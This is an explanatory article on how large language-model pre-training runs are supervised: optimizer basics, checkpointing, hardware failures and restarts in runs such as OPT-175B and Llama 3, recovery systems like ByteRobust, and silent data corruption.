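# Human interventions in large training runs: restarts, loss spikes and mid-run changes

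## What the update rule does and what surrounds it

A large language model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and training sets them. A cluster of processors feeds the network batches of text, measures how badly it predicts each next word, and shifts every weight a little to improve those predictions. The update rule is the formula for that shift, and most large runs use a variant of an algorithm called Adam. The longest phase of training, pre-training, repeats this step hundreds of thousands of times over weeks or months. During that time machines break, the prediction error sometimes jumps without warning, and engineers stop the run, go back to a saved copy and try again, sometimes with different settings or data. Run supervision here means all the software and people that watch and correct a run from outside the update rule.

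The finished model from a large run doesn't show how much of its low error the update rule achieved alone. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which publishes full logs of its runs, pre-trained its largest model for 450,000 steps. According to *K2-Horizon* (2026), that run restarted 40 times from a saved copy older than the latest one. A plot of the steps that led to the final model omits the training discarded in those restarts.

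### One training step

A step starts with a batch of token sequences, where a token is a word or a piece of one. For the largest K2-Horizon model, which has about 375 billion weights, a batch was 4,096 sequences of 8,192 tokens each. At every position the network assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the whole batch. A loss of 0.9 corresponds to a typical probability of about 41% for the right token. The processors then work backwards through the network to compute the gradient, which is how fast the loss would change as each weight moved alone. Moving the weights a small enough distance against the gradient lowers the loss on this batch.

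Most large runs clip the gradient before using it. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, proposed the usual form. Take the gradients of all the weights as one long vector $g$, compute its length $\|g\|$, and if that length reaches a threshold $c$, replace

$$g \leftarrow \frac{c}{\|g\|}\, g .$$

The direction stays the same and the length becomes $c$. They argued that the loss surface can have steep walls, where an ordinary step throws the weights far out of the valley they were descending, while a shortened step leaves them close by. In the K2-Horizon run, clipping with a threshold of 1.0 took effect on only about 1.5% of steps in the first phase of pre-training and 0.5% in the second.

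Then comes Adam. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, keep two running averages for every weight:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2 .$$

Here $t$ is the step number, $g_t$ is that weight's gradient at step $t$ (after any clipping), $m_t$ is the running average of the gradient and $v_t$ that of its square. The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, both just below 1, set how slowly old gradients fade. Meta's OPT-175B and the K2-Horizon models both used 0.9 and 0.95, so the first average reaches back roughly ten steps and the second roughly twenty. Both averages start at zero and are therefore too small at first, which a division corrects before the weight $\theta$ moves:

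$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}, \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}.$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the step size, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. AdamW, the variant used to train both OPT-175B and K2-Horizon, also shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step.

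If a weight's recent gradients agree in sign, the fraction in the last formula is close to 1 or −1 and the weight moves by about $\alpha$. If they cancel, the weight hardly moves. Multiplying all the gradients by a hundred leaves the fraction unchanged, because the factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Kingma and Ba could therefore say that $\alpha$ roughly bounds the size of every step.

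Even if each step is bounded, a bad batch can still do harm because the averages carry its effect into later steps. For example, suppose a weight's gradient has been 1 for a long time, with $\beta_1 = 0.9$, and one batch produces a gradient of −100. The average $m$ drops from 1 to −9.1. Even if every later gradient is 1, $m$ stays below zero for another 21 steps, and the weight moves against its usual direction throughout. If clipping had first cut the −100 to −1, $m$ would have fallen only to 0.8.

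No theorem in the original paper guarantees that Adam will get a language model to a low loss. Kingma and Ba offered a convergence proof for convex (bowl-shaped) losses, with a learning rate that falls as one over the square root of the step number. They wrote that the analysis does not apply to non-convex problems such as multi-layer networks, and they relied on experiments for those.

In practice $\alpha$ follows a schedule, rising from near zero during a warm-up of a few thousand steps, while the running averages are still based on few gradients, and then either staying constant or declining. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) gives the plan for OPT-175B as a linear rise over 2,000 steps and a linear decline to 10% of the peak over 300 billion tokens. The K2 Team lowered $\alpha$ during pre-training only for its smallest model. For the other five, it kept $\alpha$ at the peak to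 the end and averaged the last few saved copies of each model as a substitute for the decline.

The peak learning rate has to be found by trial. In *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, a lecture from Argonne National Laboratory, Foreman (2026) recommends doing short test runs at rising rates until the gradient overflows and the loss becomes NaN (not a number), then choosing a rate just below that point. In his tests of a model with 80 billion weights, several optimizers failed this way within the first fifteen steps. His remedy is a long warm-up together with clipping.

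People choose the peak learning rate, the warm-up, the clipping threshold and the two constants before the first step, so even a run that nobody touches reflects human judgement. Asking what the update rule did "alone" makes sense only if we treat those settings as given and look at what happened after the start.

### Why one broken processor stops the job

A large model does not fit on one processor. Foreman counts 16 bytes per weight for training with Adam: two for a working copy of the weight, two for its gradient, and twelve for a more precise copy and the two running averages. For 375 billion weights, that makes 6 terabytes. The graphics processors (GPUs) in the K2-Horizon cluster hold 141 gigabytes each, so by this count the model would need 43 of them before processing any text. Finishing the training within months takes far more GPUs. Each group of GPUs processes its own share of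 the batch, then the groups combine their gradients and apply the same update.

This training is synchronous, meaning that no GPU begins the next step until every GPU has finished the current one. This keeps all copies of the weights the same, much as if one processor had handled the whole batch, but it also means that one failed GPU leaves thousands of others waiting. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, add that the communication software typically needs a complete list of participants at start-up, so the whole job has to reconnect and reload after a failure. Foreman calculates that if one server fails about once a year, a job on 16,000 servers has about 44 failures a day. Salpekar and colleagues, most of them at Meta, built a system in which the healthy groups keep training while the broken one recovers, but by their account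 most large systems are still fully synchronous.

### What a checkpoint has to hold

The saved copy from which a run resumes is a checkpoint, and the weights alone are not enough for one. Wan, Han and colleagues (2024), in *ByteCheckpoint*, list what training jobs at ByteDance save:

- the weights, including the more precise copy
- Adam's two running averages for every weight
- the step number and the state of the learning-rate schedule
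- the position of the data loader, the program that supplies batches, with any text it has read but not yet packed into one
- the state of the random number generator.

If a checkpoint leaves out part of the training state, the resumed run will differ from the original. Without the data position, the model sees some text twice or misses some. Without the running averages, Adam starts them again from zero. The K2 Team reset the averages on purpose when it switched its largest model to a new data mixture halfway through pre-training, and it warmed the learning rate up again over 1,000 steps to soften the change.

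Saving all this takes space and time. Foreman measured 232 gigabytes for a model with 20 billion weights, and a pause of about 24 seconds if training waits for the data to be written. Saving more often slows the run but reduces the work lost in a crash; the K2 Team saved about every 250 steps. The number of GPUs may also change between the crash and the restart. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, therefore record each saved piece by its place in the whole model, so that a run can resume on a different arrangement of machines.

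In small tests, a run resumed from a complete checkpoint continues as if it had never stopped. *Checkmate* (2025) describes an image-recognition network trained twice from the same random seed for 500 steps, once without a break and once with a halt and a restore at every second step. The two loss curves coincide. *SOLAR* (2026), a paper on learning-rate control, reports a harsher test in which the learning rate was forced to eight times its value and the last checkpoint was then restored. With identical data, the restored run matched the undisturbed one to within three parts in ten million. Production runs are harder to repeat bit for bit, because the fastest GPU routines may add the same numbers in a different order each time. Salpekar and colleagues had to switch off some of those optimizations to get exact repeats on a single machine when they were looking for faulty hardware. A resumed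 large run can be expected to follow nearly the old path, though the small differences may matter in an unstable stretch.

### An invented run

Imagine a run of 100,000 steps with a checkpoint every 500.

In a *restart*, the run resumes from its latest checkpoint with nothing else changed. For example, if a GPU fails at step 12,340, software replaces the machine, loads the checkpoint from step 12,000 and repeats 340 steps on the same data.

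At step 30,210 the loss jumps from 2.1 to 6 and stays up, a sudden rise called a *loss spike*. The problem may have begun before the latest checkpoint, at step 30,000, so the engineer on duty loads the one from step 29,000 instead. Going back further than the latest checkpoint is called a *rollback*. The run trains on the same data again, and the loss jumps again at step 30,210. She reloads the checkpoint from step 29,000, but this time she sets the data loader to skip the batches used in steps 30,150 to 30,250. This is called *batch skipping*, and the spike does not return.

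A *mid-run change* is a change to the settings, data, code or architecture of a training run while it is in progress. For example, an engineer might halve the learning rate when the loss becomes jittery at step 61,000, then let the run continue.

An *intervention* is a deliberate human decision that alters the course of a run. The engineer's rollback, the skipped batches and the halved learning rate all qualify. The swap at step 12,340 does not, because it involved no human decision. The rollback would not have qualified either if a monitoring program had ordered it. The K2 Team uses nearly the same definition. It treats automatic restarts as routine and reserves the word for deliberate human changes to configuration, data or code.

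The final model was produced by steps 1 to 29,000 of the original run and all later steps of the third attempt, a chain called the accepted trajectory. The cluster also computed 340 steps before the GPU died and 1,210 in each of the two failed attempts, 2,760 in all, on what are called erased branches. The final weights include none of those updates, but the engineer used what happened on these branches to decide which data to leave out, so they still influenced the model.

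### What the records leave out

For real runs, outsiders depend on what the developers wrote down. The most direct record is a logbook of notes by the people on shift, such as the one Meta released for OPT-175B. It can preserve reasons and wrong guesses, but only for events that somebody noted, and automatic restarts are easily missed. Zhang and colleagues report at least 35 manual restarts after hardware failures, but they could only estimate that there were more than 70 automatic ones, based on how many machines they had taken out of service. A chronicle, like the one for the multilingual model BLOOM, retells a run as a connected story. This is easier to follow, but the writer chooses which incidents to include.

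Technical reports cover the subject more briefly. The OPT paper spends a few paragraphs on it and refers the reader to the logbook for exact details. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a rota with two people on call at a time in 24-hour shifts, and alerts for loss spikes and for crashes that software has not repaired within the expected time. A rota is evidence that a team was ready to step in, but it doesn't show how often the team did so or with what effect.

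Public step-by-step logs, by contrast, show what happened more clearly than why. The K2 Team released logs for 58 training runs along with 380 checkpoints, so anyone can count the spikes, including those on erased branches. But the team classifies each resumption by how far the run went back, regardless of what triggered it, so its 40 rollbacks include some triggered by a monitoring program and others by engineers.

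Most closed frontier developers publish little about how they supervise training runs. A list of public training logbooks in ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024), part of an online handbook for engineers, had six entries in February 2024. They came from BigScience (the collaboration behind BLOOM), Meta, the Chinese group THUDM, Hugging Face and Bloomberg, and none came from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The K2 Team notes that even when developers release a model's weights, they rarely release the data, intermediate states and decisions behind it. The public evidence on run supervision therefore comes mostly from teams that chose to be open, and it cannot show whether the largest closed runs need more or less rescuing than theirs.

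## Hardware failures and automatic restarts

Most stops in a large run come from hardware faults, such as a failed memory chip or a dropped network link, rather than from problems with learning. After each one, the job has to restart. Restarts barely change the final weights, but a run on thousands of GPUs would never finish without them.

### From a dead GPU to the next new step

A stopped job can't be restarted until a person or a program notices that it has stopped. A crash is easy to notice because it leaves an error message. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual delay at about a minute. A hang is harder to notice because no error appears while every GPU waits for another. The communication software times out only after ten minutes to an hour, depending on its settings. Wan and colleagues' system, ByteRobust, checks the network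 every 30 seconds, the GPUs every 10 and the operating system every 2, so it can catch a broken part long before the timeout.

Engineers then have to find the faulty machine among thousands. At Meta, Salpekar and colleagues use a program that collects records from all GPUs every 5 to 20 seconds. When a job hangs, the program identifies which exchange of data is holding up all the others, then which GPUs never joined that exchange or joined and got stuck. To test the program, the team injected about 1,500 failures into jobs of a few hundred GPUs, and it identified the right server in 97.8% of cases.

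ByteRobust compares stack traces, which list the functions each process is executing. Healthy machines mostly show the same trace. The system looks for a group that includes all the machines with different traces, such as the machines that hold successive layers of one copy of the model, and removes the whole group. In a job on 9,600 GPUs, it can remove eight machines when only one or two are faulty. Wan and colleagues accept the loss of healthy machines because a longer search would leave the rest of the cluster idle.

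After some faults, a job can restart on the same machines. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 504 GPUs whose recovery software chooses its response based on numeric fault codes from the GPU driver. If a GPU loses its connection to the server, the software isolates the server and moves the job to a spare. If a program tries to read an invalid memory address, the software restarts the job without replacing any machines.

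Teams keep spare machines ready to replace any that must be removed, because sending the whole job back to the cluster's queue took up to five minutes in Meta's tests. *LLM360 K2* (2025) trained a model with 65 billion weights on 60 servers and kept four more as spares. ByteRobust calculates how many spares it needs from the daily failure rate of a single machine. It assumes that machines fail independently and holds enough spares to cover 99% of cases, which comes to four for a job on 1,024 machines. The spares have already run self-tests and loaded their software, and they wait in a low-power mode.

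Every process then restarts, connects to the others and loads the checkpoint. Salpekar and colleagues found that connecting took 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds on 98,000. The first step after a restart can take several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds, because the software must compile code and fill its queue of training data. The whole restart took up to ten minutes on 98,000 GPUs.

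Finally, the run repeats the steps it had taken since the latest checkpoint, on average half the interval between two checkpoints. This is the only part of the restart in which the run updates the model's weights.

### OPT-175B and Llama 3 405B

Meta trained OPT-175B on 992 GPUs between November 2021 and January 2022, and much of the recovery from hardware failures was manual. At each of the 35 or more manual restarts, Zhang and colleagues paused the run, used diagnostic tests to find the faulty machines, took them out of service and resumed from the last checkpoint. Software does this work in other runs, so these restarts don't count as interventions.

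Over the two months, the team replaced more than 100 machines, nearly as many as the 124 eight-GPU machines the job used at a time. The estimate of 70 or more automatic restarts comes from subtracting the 35 manual restarts from the number of machines replaced, which assumes about one machine per restart. If the diagnostics often flagged several machines at once, there were fewer automatic restarts than estimated.

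The uptime of Meta's OPT-175B run can be roughly estimated from its total computation. Meta put the total at $4.3 \times 10^{23}$ operations, and each GPU reached up to 147 trillion operations a second. At that speed, 992 GPUs would have needed 34 days. The run took 63 calendar days, or 56 by one count from inside the team, which gives an uptime of 54% to 61%. Some accounts give 1,024 GPUs, which lowers the range to 52% to 59%. The true uptime was probably higher, because 147 trillion was the highest speed reached, not the average. Hardware failures also don't explain all of the lost time, since the team went back to older checkpoints and lowered the learning rate when the loss diverged.

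Meta's Llama 3 405B needed far less manual work, although it ran on more than sixteen times as many GPUs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers 54 days of its pre-training on 16,384 GPUs, during which the job stopped 466 times. Of these stops, 47 were planned, either for automated maintenance such as firmware upgrades or for operators to change the configuration or data. The other 419 were unexpected. Meta's engineers report that only three of them needed significant manual work and that automation handled the rest. Effective training time, the share of elapsed time spent on useful training, was above 90%.

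The table compares the causes of the unexpected interruptions with those that Salpekar and colleagues recorded for a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. The percentages are calculated from the counts.

| Cause | Llama 3 405B | Job on 32,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU (computation) | 148 (35%) | 50 (7%) |
| GPU main memory | 72 (17%) | 155 (23%) |
| Software bugs | 54 (13%) | 48 (7%) |
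| Network switches and cables | 35 (8%) | 36 (5%) |
| Unplanned host maintenance | 32 (8%) | 42 (6%) |
| Communication timeouts | 7 (2%) | 61 (9%) |
| Numerical errors and silent data corruption | 6 (1%) | 37 (5%) |
| Devices on the server's internal PCIe connection | not listed | 122 (18%) |
| All other causes | 65 (16%) | 127 (19%) |
| Total | 419 | 678 |

Meta's Llama 3 paper lists faulty GPUs as the cause of 148 of 419 unexpected interruptions and gives the share as 30.1%, but 148 of 419 is 35.3%. The percentage is probably the error, because the counts for all causes add up to exactly 419. By count, GPU faults of every kind caused 268 interruptions, or 64%, compared with the 58.7% given in the paper's text.

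Faulty GPU computation was also the top cause of failures in the larger job at first. Salpekar and colleagues attribute its decline to fixes for specific faults and a policy of quickly isolating faulty GPUs. Memory then became the top cause, and a firmware bug caused a new kind of failure by locking storage drives into read-only mode. Even so, the job spent 95% to 97% of its time on effective training.

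Few teams had automation like Meta's in the early 2020s. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) describes developers taking turns on call to restart interrupted jobs, because the training frameworks of the time had no automatic recovery. MegaScale, an earlier ByteDance system, went through more than 100 recoveries during a run of several weeks on over 10,000 GPUs, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). It could detect a hang from a sudden drop in network traffic, but engineers still had to find the faulty machine. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes queueing a new job by hand after every error, but notes that the scheduler on such clusters can start a follow-up job automatically, which removes much of this work.

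### The odds of an undisturbed run

The run had 419 unexpected stops in 54 days, or one every 3.1 hours. Wan and colleagues quote a hardware failure every 2.78 hours for the same run, but that figure includes all 466 interruptions, even the planned ones. With 16,384 GPUs, the unexpected stops come to one per 50,700 GPU-hours, or one every 5.8 years for a single GPU. The 268 GPU faults alone come to one about every nine years per GPU. The individual parts are quite reliable, but interruptions are frequent because the job uses so many parts and stops when any one fails.

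Suppose failures strike at random and at a constant rate, with a mean time $M$ between them. The chance of getting through a time $T$ without any is then

$$P(\text{no failure}) = e^{-T/M}.$$

The chance of running without a failure is 37% for 3.1 hours and about 1 in 2,300 for a full day. For all 54 days, $T/M$ is 419, so the chance is $e^{-419}$, or about $10^{-182}$. The exact exponent is unreliable because real failures are not independent, since one bad machine may stop the job several times before anyone removes it. But without checkpoints, each failure would have sent the run back to its first step, and Llama 3's training would not have finished.

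The run could not have finished without its restarts, but they did not affect the direction in which the weights moved. Any long calculation on the same machines would have needed them, even a weather simulation with no learning in it. Asking how much of a run's convergence comes from infrastructure can mean asking whether the run needed it to finish or whether it influenced the direction of the weights. For an ordinary restart, the answer is yes to the first question and no to the second.

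The failure rate per GPU varies widely between clusters. OPT-175B had roughly 105 hardware restarts, or one per 1.4 to 1.6 GPU-years, about four times the rate of Llama 3. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a mean time to failure of 7.9 hours for 1,024-GPU jobs at Meta, or one failure per 0.9 GPU-years. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) records one or two GPU failures a week on BLOOM's 384 GPUs, or one per 3.7 to 7.4 GPU-years. Lablup logged 17 failures in 55 days on its 504 GPUs, or one per 4.5 GPU-years. Meta's 32,000-GPU job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, or one per 9.5 GPU-years at eight GPUs per server.

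These counts are not strictly comparable; for example, BLOOM's covers only GPUs, while Llama 3's includes software bugs. Still, they vary tenfold, so any forecast for a larger cluster depends heavily on which past job it starts from.

### How often to save a checkpoint

The best interval between checkpoints follows from a short calculation in Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling*. Let $c$ be the time for which training waits during a save, $t$ the time between saves and $M$ the mean time between failures. Saving costs a share $c/t$ of the running time. A failure comes on average halfway between two saves and costs $t/2$ of repeated work, and this happens once every $M$. The total share of time lost is therefore

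$$L(t) = \frac{c}{t} + \frac{t}{2M}.$$

Setting the derivative $-c/t^2 + 1/(2M)$ to zero gives the interval with the smallest loss, and putting that back into the formula gives the loss itself:

$$t^* = \sqrt{2cM}, \qquad L(t^*) = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{M}}.$$

If a save holds up training for one minute and failures come every 186 minutes on average, as they did for Llama 3, the best interval between saves is $\sqrt{2 \times 1 \times 186} \approx 19$ minutes. The run then loses about 10.4% of its time, half to saving and half to repeating steps after failures. Engineers don't need to hit the optimum exactly, since doubling the interval raises the lost time only to 13%.

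Neither figure includes the restart. If each restart takes ten minutes, it adds $10/186$, or another 5.4%. The total of almost 16% doesn't fit Llama 3's effective training time of more than 90%, so its saves must have held up training for much less than a minute. Epoch AI estimates 2.5 seconds per save, based on the speed of Meta's storage. The formula then gives a save about every four minutes and a loss of 2.1%. Reloading after a failure, which Epoch puts at roughly five minutes, adds 2.7%. This leaves room for planned stops before losses reach 10%.

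The mean time between failures shrinks as the cluster grows, so with the same save time, four times as many GPUs double the share of time lost. ByteRobust largely avoids this by copying each GPU's training state into another machine's memory when the network would otherwise be idle. It chooses a machine outside the groups it might later remove together, so that one removal can't destroy both copies. In tests on up to 16,384 GPUs, training waited at most 0.04 seconds per save. Saving after every step, so that a failure loses little more than one step of work, slowed training by less than 0.9%. The ordinary method of stopping to write each checkpoint cut training to about 40% of its normal speed when used that often.

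When a save takes only seconds, most of the remaining loss comes from the restart. Epoch AI concludes that failures would overwhelm a Llama-sized run with ordinary checkpoints only at around 70 million GPUs. Epoch gets that threshold by comparing the time between failures with the 2.5 seconds a save takes, which leaves out the restart. At Llama 3's failure rate, a cluster of about 600,000 GPUs would fail every five minutes. If a restart also took five minutes and stopped every GPU, the run would hardly advance. Epoch's conclusion may still hold, but only if restarts become much faster or no longer stop the whole cluster.

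### Recovery as a fixed sequence of attempts

ByteRobust tries the simplest remedy first and tries others if the job fails again. If a check clearly identifies one faulty machine, the system removes it and restarts the job. Otherwise, it pauses training and tests the GPUs and the network. If all tests pass, it treats the fault as temporary and restarts on the same machines. If the job fails again, it reverts the latest change to the training code. As a last resort, it reruns parts of the job on groups of machines to find the faulty group.

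Across 19 jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs, removing a machine after a check resolved 33% of failures, retrying resolved 23%, and undoing a code change resolved 9%, while only 1% needed the group tests.

Wan and colleagues report an effective training time of up to 97% for a three-month run on 9,600 GPUs. This is higher than Llama 3's figure, but it is hard to tell how much of the difference is due to the ByteRobust software, because the cluster was smaller and there is no comparable run without ByteRobust. The whole platform had 38,236 explicit failures across 778,135 jobs in the three months, but *The Ghost in the Datacenter* mistakenly attributes all of those failures to this one run.

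The reported times for handling errors in the GPU's software layer also measure different things. ByteRobust's average of 93 seconds starts after it has located the fault, whereas the 518 seconds reported for stress tests chosen from the error logs is the time spent locating it. Restarts after a code change allow a fairer comparison because both methods had the same task. On 1,024 machines, ByteRobust resumed in 65 seconds by keeping the machines and their software environment in place, while sending the job back through the queue took 768 seconds.

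A smaller team, made up of Lablup and four partner organisations, had more modest results on the 504-GPU cluster that trained Solar Open, a model with 102 billion weights. Their software retried failed jobs automatically at a median interval of 11 minutes, which can work only once the cause of the failure is gone. It made 73 attempts in 12 chains of retries, and four of the chains (33%) ended with the job running again, compared with 12.5% when people did the restarting. Median downtime fell from 3.3 hours to 1.9. With only 12 chains, one more success or failure would shift the success rate by eight points, and people may have had the harder cases.

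The same team looked for warning signs before GPUs failed. They compared 751 cluster measurements from around the time of ten failures and found none that stood out consistently across failure types, so their recovery still begins only after a failure.

### Training on without the broken machine

Salpekar and colleagues tested their system on 98,000 GPUs, split into 12 groups of 8,192 that each held a full copy of the model. When one group fails, the healthy groups keep training. Once repaired, the failed group copies the current weights and optimizer state from a healthy one while the others compute their next step. It contributes a gradient of zero to that step, receives the combined gradient from the others, and applies the same update. After that, it has the same weights as the other groups and processes its normal share of the data.

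Salpekar and colleagues deliberately shut down one group of GPUs. The other groups paused for about three minutes when it failed and for roughly another 100 seconds when it rejoined. Half of the first pause came from a software bug and a mechanism that smooths sudden changes in power use. Such smoothing is useful at this scale because power draw can change by tens of megawatts when all the GPUs in a cluster stop together, as Meta had already seen with Llama 3. The team expected that fixing the bug and the smoothing delay would cut the total pause to about three minutes, but had not yet repeated the test.

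They assume a failure every 18 minutes. A conventional restart of ten minutes then leaves 8 minutes of training out of every 18, or 44%. With the new method, the cluster stands still for three minutes and runs on 11 of its 12 groups for seven, which gives

$$\frac{8 + 7 \times \tfrac{11}{12}}{18} \approx 80\%.$$

The comparison depends heavily on the 18-minute figure. At the failure rate of the team's own 32,000-GPU job, a 100,000-GPU job would fail only about every 50 minutes. Conventional restarts would then leave 80% of the time for training, and the new method 93%. The new method would still be better, but conventional restarts would be wasteful rather than unworkable.

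Unlike an ordinary restart, this form of recovery also changes the training itself. While one group is missing, each update uses a batch about 8% smaller than planned. To test whether this harms the model, the team trained smaller models on 256 GPUs and removed groups on a schedule. Even when three groups were missing for 4,000 steps at a time, twice in every 11,000 steps, the final loss was indistinguishable from that of an undisturbed run. The loss fluctuated more during training, but multiplying the learning rate by the square root of the share of healthy groups smoothed this out. With 11 of 12 groups healthy, this lowers the rate by about 4%. With this adjustment, the supervising software changes the learning rate when a machine fails, so it is no longer fully separate from the update rule.

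*SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for keeping the batch whole when a machine fails. Each share of the data is given to several groups in advance, so that another machine can supply the missing part of the gradient. This requires two to three times the computation. In simulations of up to 600,000 GPUs, the method shortened training by 40% to 50% compared with older schemes that also duplicate the work. Compared with ordinary checkpoints and restarts, doubling the computation would save time only if failures were already taking up more than half of it. Nobody has yet tried the method on a cluster as large as those simulated.

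A partial restart is easier in reinforcement learning, a later phase of training in which the model generates answers and learns from their scores. Some machines generate while others train, so one group can keep running when the other fails. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) describes RobustRL, which restarts only the group that failed. In a test that injected a fault every ten training steps, restarts took less than 5% of total time with RobustRL, compared with 20% with ByteRobust, which restarts both groups.

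### What still reaches a person

When people at ByteDance stop a job, they most often do so to change its code or data. These manual restarts made up 9,582, or 17%, of about 55,000 incidents on the platform in three months. They accounted for 20 of the 175 incidents in the three-month run on 9,600 GPUs, and 31 of 125 in a one-month run of a newer type of model whose code needed more tuning. ByteRobust applies the engineers' urgent fixes at once and holds their other changes until the next failure stops the job, or for at most a day by default. After some of these restarts, the engineers repeat a few old steps to check that the new code reproduces the earlier loss exactly.

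People also diagnose failed machines, usually after training has resumed without them. In one case, a ByteDance job hung during an evaluation, and the ByteRobust system removed six machines and continued with spares. Several days of stress tests then showed that two of the six had defective processor cores. When the system undoes a code change and the job recovers, the responsible team looks for the mistake while training continues.

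It is not always clear which servers to exclude from a run. On the cluster Lablup describes, operators could exclude a server from large jobs for a confirmed fault, for a slowdown, or as a precaution. Three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of these exclusions. Slow servers gave no error code and the cluster did not record the speed of individual steps, so operators noticed them only by comparing sessions.

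Some problems also lie outside any single machine. The same cluster had a storage bottleneck that appeared with 60 servers but not in tests with two to four. Several of the five organisations had to share their monitoring data to find it.

Numerical errors take the longest to resolve. ByteRobust needed 71 minutes on average when the loss became NaN, compared with less than two minutes for the other faults in the same measurements. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, engineers traced all 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers, but each investigation took several hours to several days.

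## Faults that damage a run without stopping it

A crash stops training, so software detects it and restarts the job. Other faults, caused by defective processors or mistakes in the training software, leave the job running with slightly wrong numbers. Adam uses a corrupted gradient to update the weights just as it would a correct one. The loss usually keeps falling, though less than it should, so to spot the fault from the loss, someone has to know how far it should have fallen by then.

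### How a wrong number reaches the weights

Silent data corruption is a hardware fault that returns wrong numbers without raising an error. Memory and network links carry extra bits that reveal most errors in stored or transmitted data, but these bits don't catch errors in arithmetic. Meta attributed six of Llama 3's 419 unexpected interruptions to silent corruption, and Google reported that it occurred every week or two while training its Gemini models, according to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026). Both figures include only the cases that somebody noticed.

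*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang et al., 2026) examined 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. Only a quarter of the faults showed up in tests before deployment, while 40% appeared after about a year of use. The vendor's analysis suggested that long, heavy computation gradually changes the electrical resistance of the circuits until some results come out wrong. A GPU can therefore pass every test at the start of a run and become faulty during it.

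A wrong number in the forward computation changes the predictions and the loss, and one in the backward computation changes the gradient directly. Averaging the gradients across the groups of GPUs then spreads the error to every copy of the weights. The copies stay identical, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error. Comparing the groups' gradients before averaging doesn't reveal it either, because each group has processed different text. The next checkpoint stores the damaged weights, and restarting from it loads them again.

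### Fifteen defective machines

In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this corruption on hardware with known defects. They took 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests and paired each with a healthy one. Both machines in a pair trained the same model on the same data, using software that fixed the order of every operation. Healthy machines always gave exactly the same results, so any difference within a pair came from the defect.

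Errors build up from layer to layer and from step to step, so the team separated the two effects. To count errors within a layer, they compared the healthy and faulty machines' outputs from each of its two main blocks, attention and feed-forward, and replaced the faulty machine's output with the healthy one's before the next block began. To measure the error in a single training step, they compared the two machines' finished gradients and then copied the healthy machine's weights onto the faulty one. Finally, they let both machines train without any correction.

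Three of the 15 machines made no errors in the block-by-block test. Most of the others got less than 0.002% of values wrong in the forward pass of the attention blocks, and the worst got 2.9% wrong. The errors came in bursts. At the worst moment on one machine, the wrong values in these blocks were off by an average of more than 100 times the correct value.

The gradient changed much less. For each machine, Ma and colleagues calculated the largest relative error over all steps $j$,

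$$\max_j \frac{\|g'_j - g_j\|}{\|g_j\|},$$

where $g'_j$ is the gradient on the faulty machine and $g_j$ the one on the healthy machine. In a model of the same size as Llama 3 8B, this came to 5.1% on the worst machine and to 1% or less on nine of the 15.

When the machines trained without correction for 2,500 steps, the loss curves of all 15 were nearly identical to the healthy curve, but their weights drifted away from the healthy model's. On one machine, the weights matched the healthy model's exactly until step 450 and then diverged quickly. The drift was about equally fast on most machines, although some made far more errors than others. Ma and colleagues conclude that an error only starts the divergence, and that the shape of the loss surface determines how fast it grows.

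Weights can differ without being worse, so the team tested quality by fine-tuning an existing model, Mistral 7B, on question-answering tasks. The table combines results from the block test, the gradient test and fine-tuning on one of those tasks, CosmosQA.

| Machine | Wrong values in attention blocks, forward pass | Largest gradient error | Accuracy on CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | none | none | 90.8% |
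| Node 11 | 2.9% | 5.1% | 90.6% |
| Node 10 | 0.48% | 1.0% | 90.0% |
| Node 2 | none | 0.2% | 90.8% |
| Node 6 | 1.7 per billion | 0.4% | 0% |

Node 11 made the most errors and still produced a good model. Node 6 made very few, but its loss spiked near the end of fine-tuning and the resulting model got every question wrong. Nodes 4 and 7 had spikes earlier, and training recovered in time. Each machine had only one run, so Node 6 may have been unlucky, but the frequency of errors didn't reliably predict the damage. Apart from Node 6, the faulty machines altered the answers no more than changing the order of the training data on a healthy machine did, which altered 6.7% of them.

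These experiments could overstate or understate the danger to a large run. Each model trained entirely on one faulty machine, which would supply only a small part of the averaged gradient in a job on thousands of GPUs. But the 2,500 steps covered only about 2.6 billion tokens, while large runs use trillions. The block-by-block comparison also slowed the machines, and less heavily loaded machines made fewer errors.

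Other researchers inject artificial errors so they can choose where a fault occurs. Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) did this in models with 60 million to 1.3 billion weights in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*. Some errors caused NaNs or brief spikes, and others changed the weights permanently. The researchers could limit the damage by watching for suspicious updates and recomputing the latest step.

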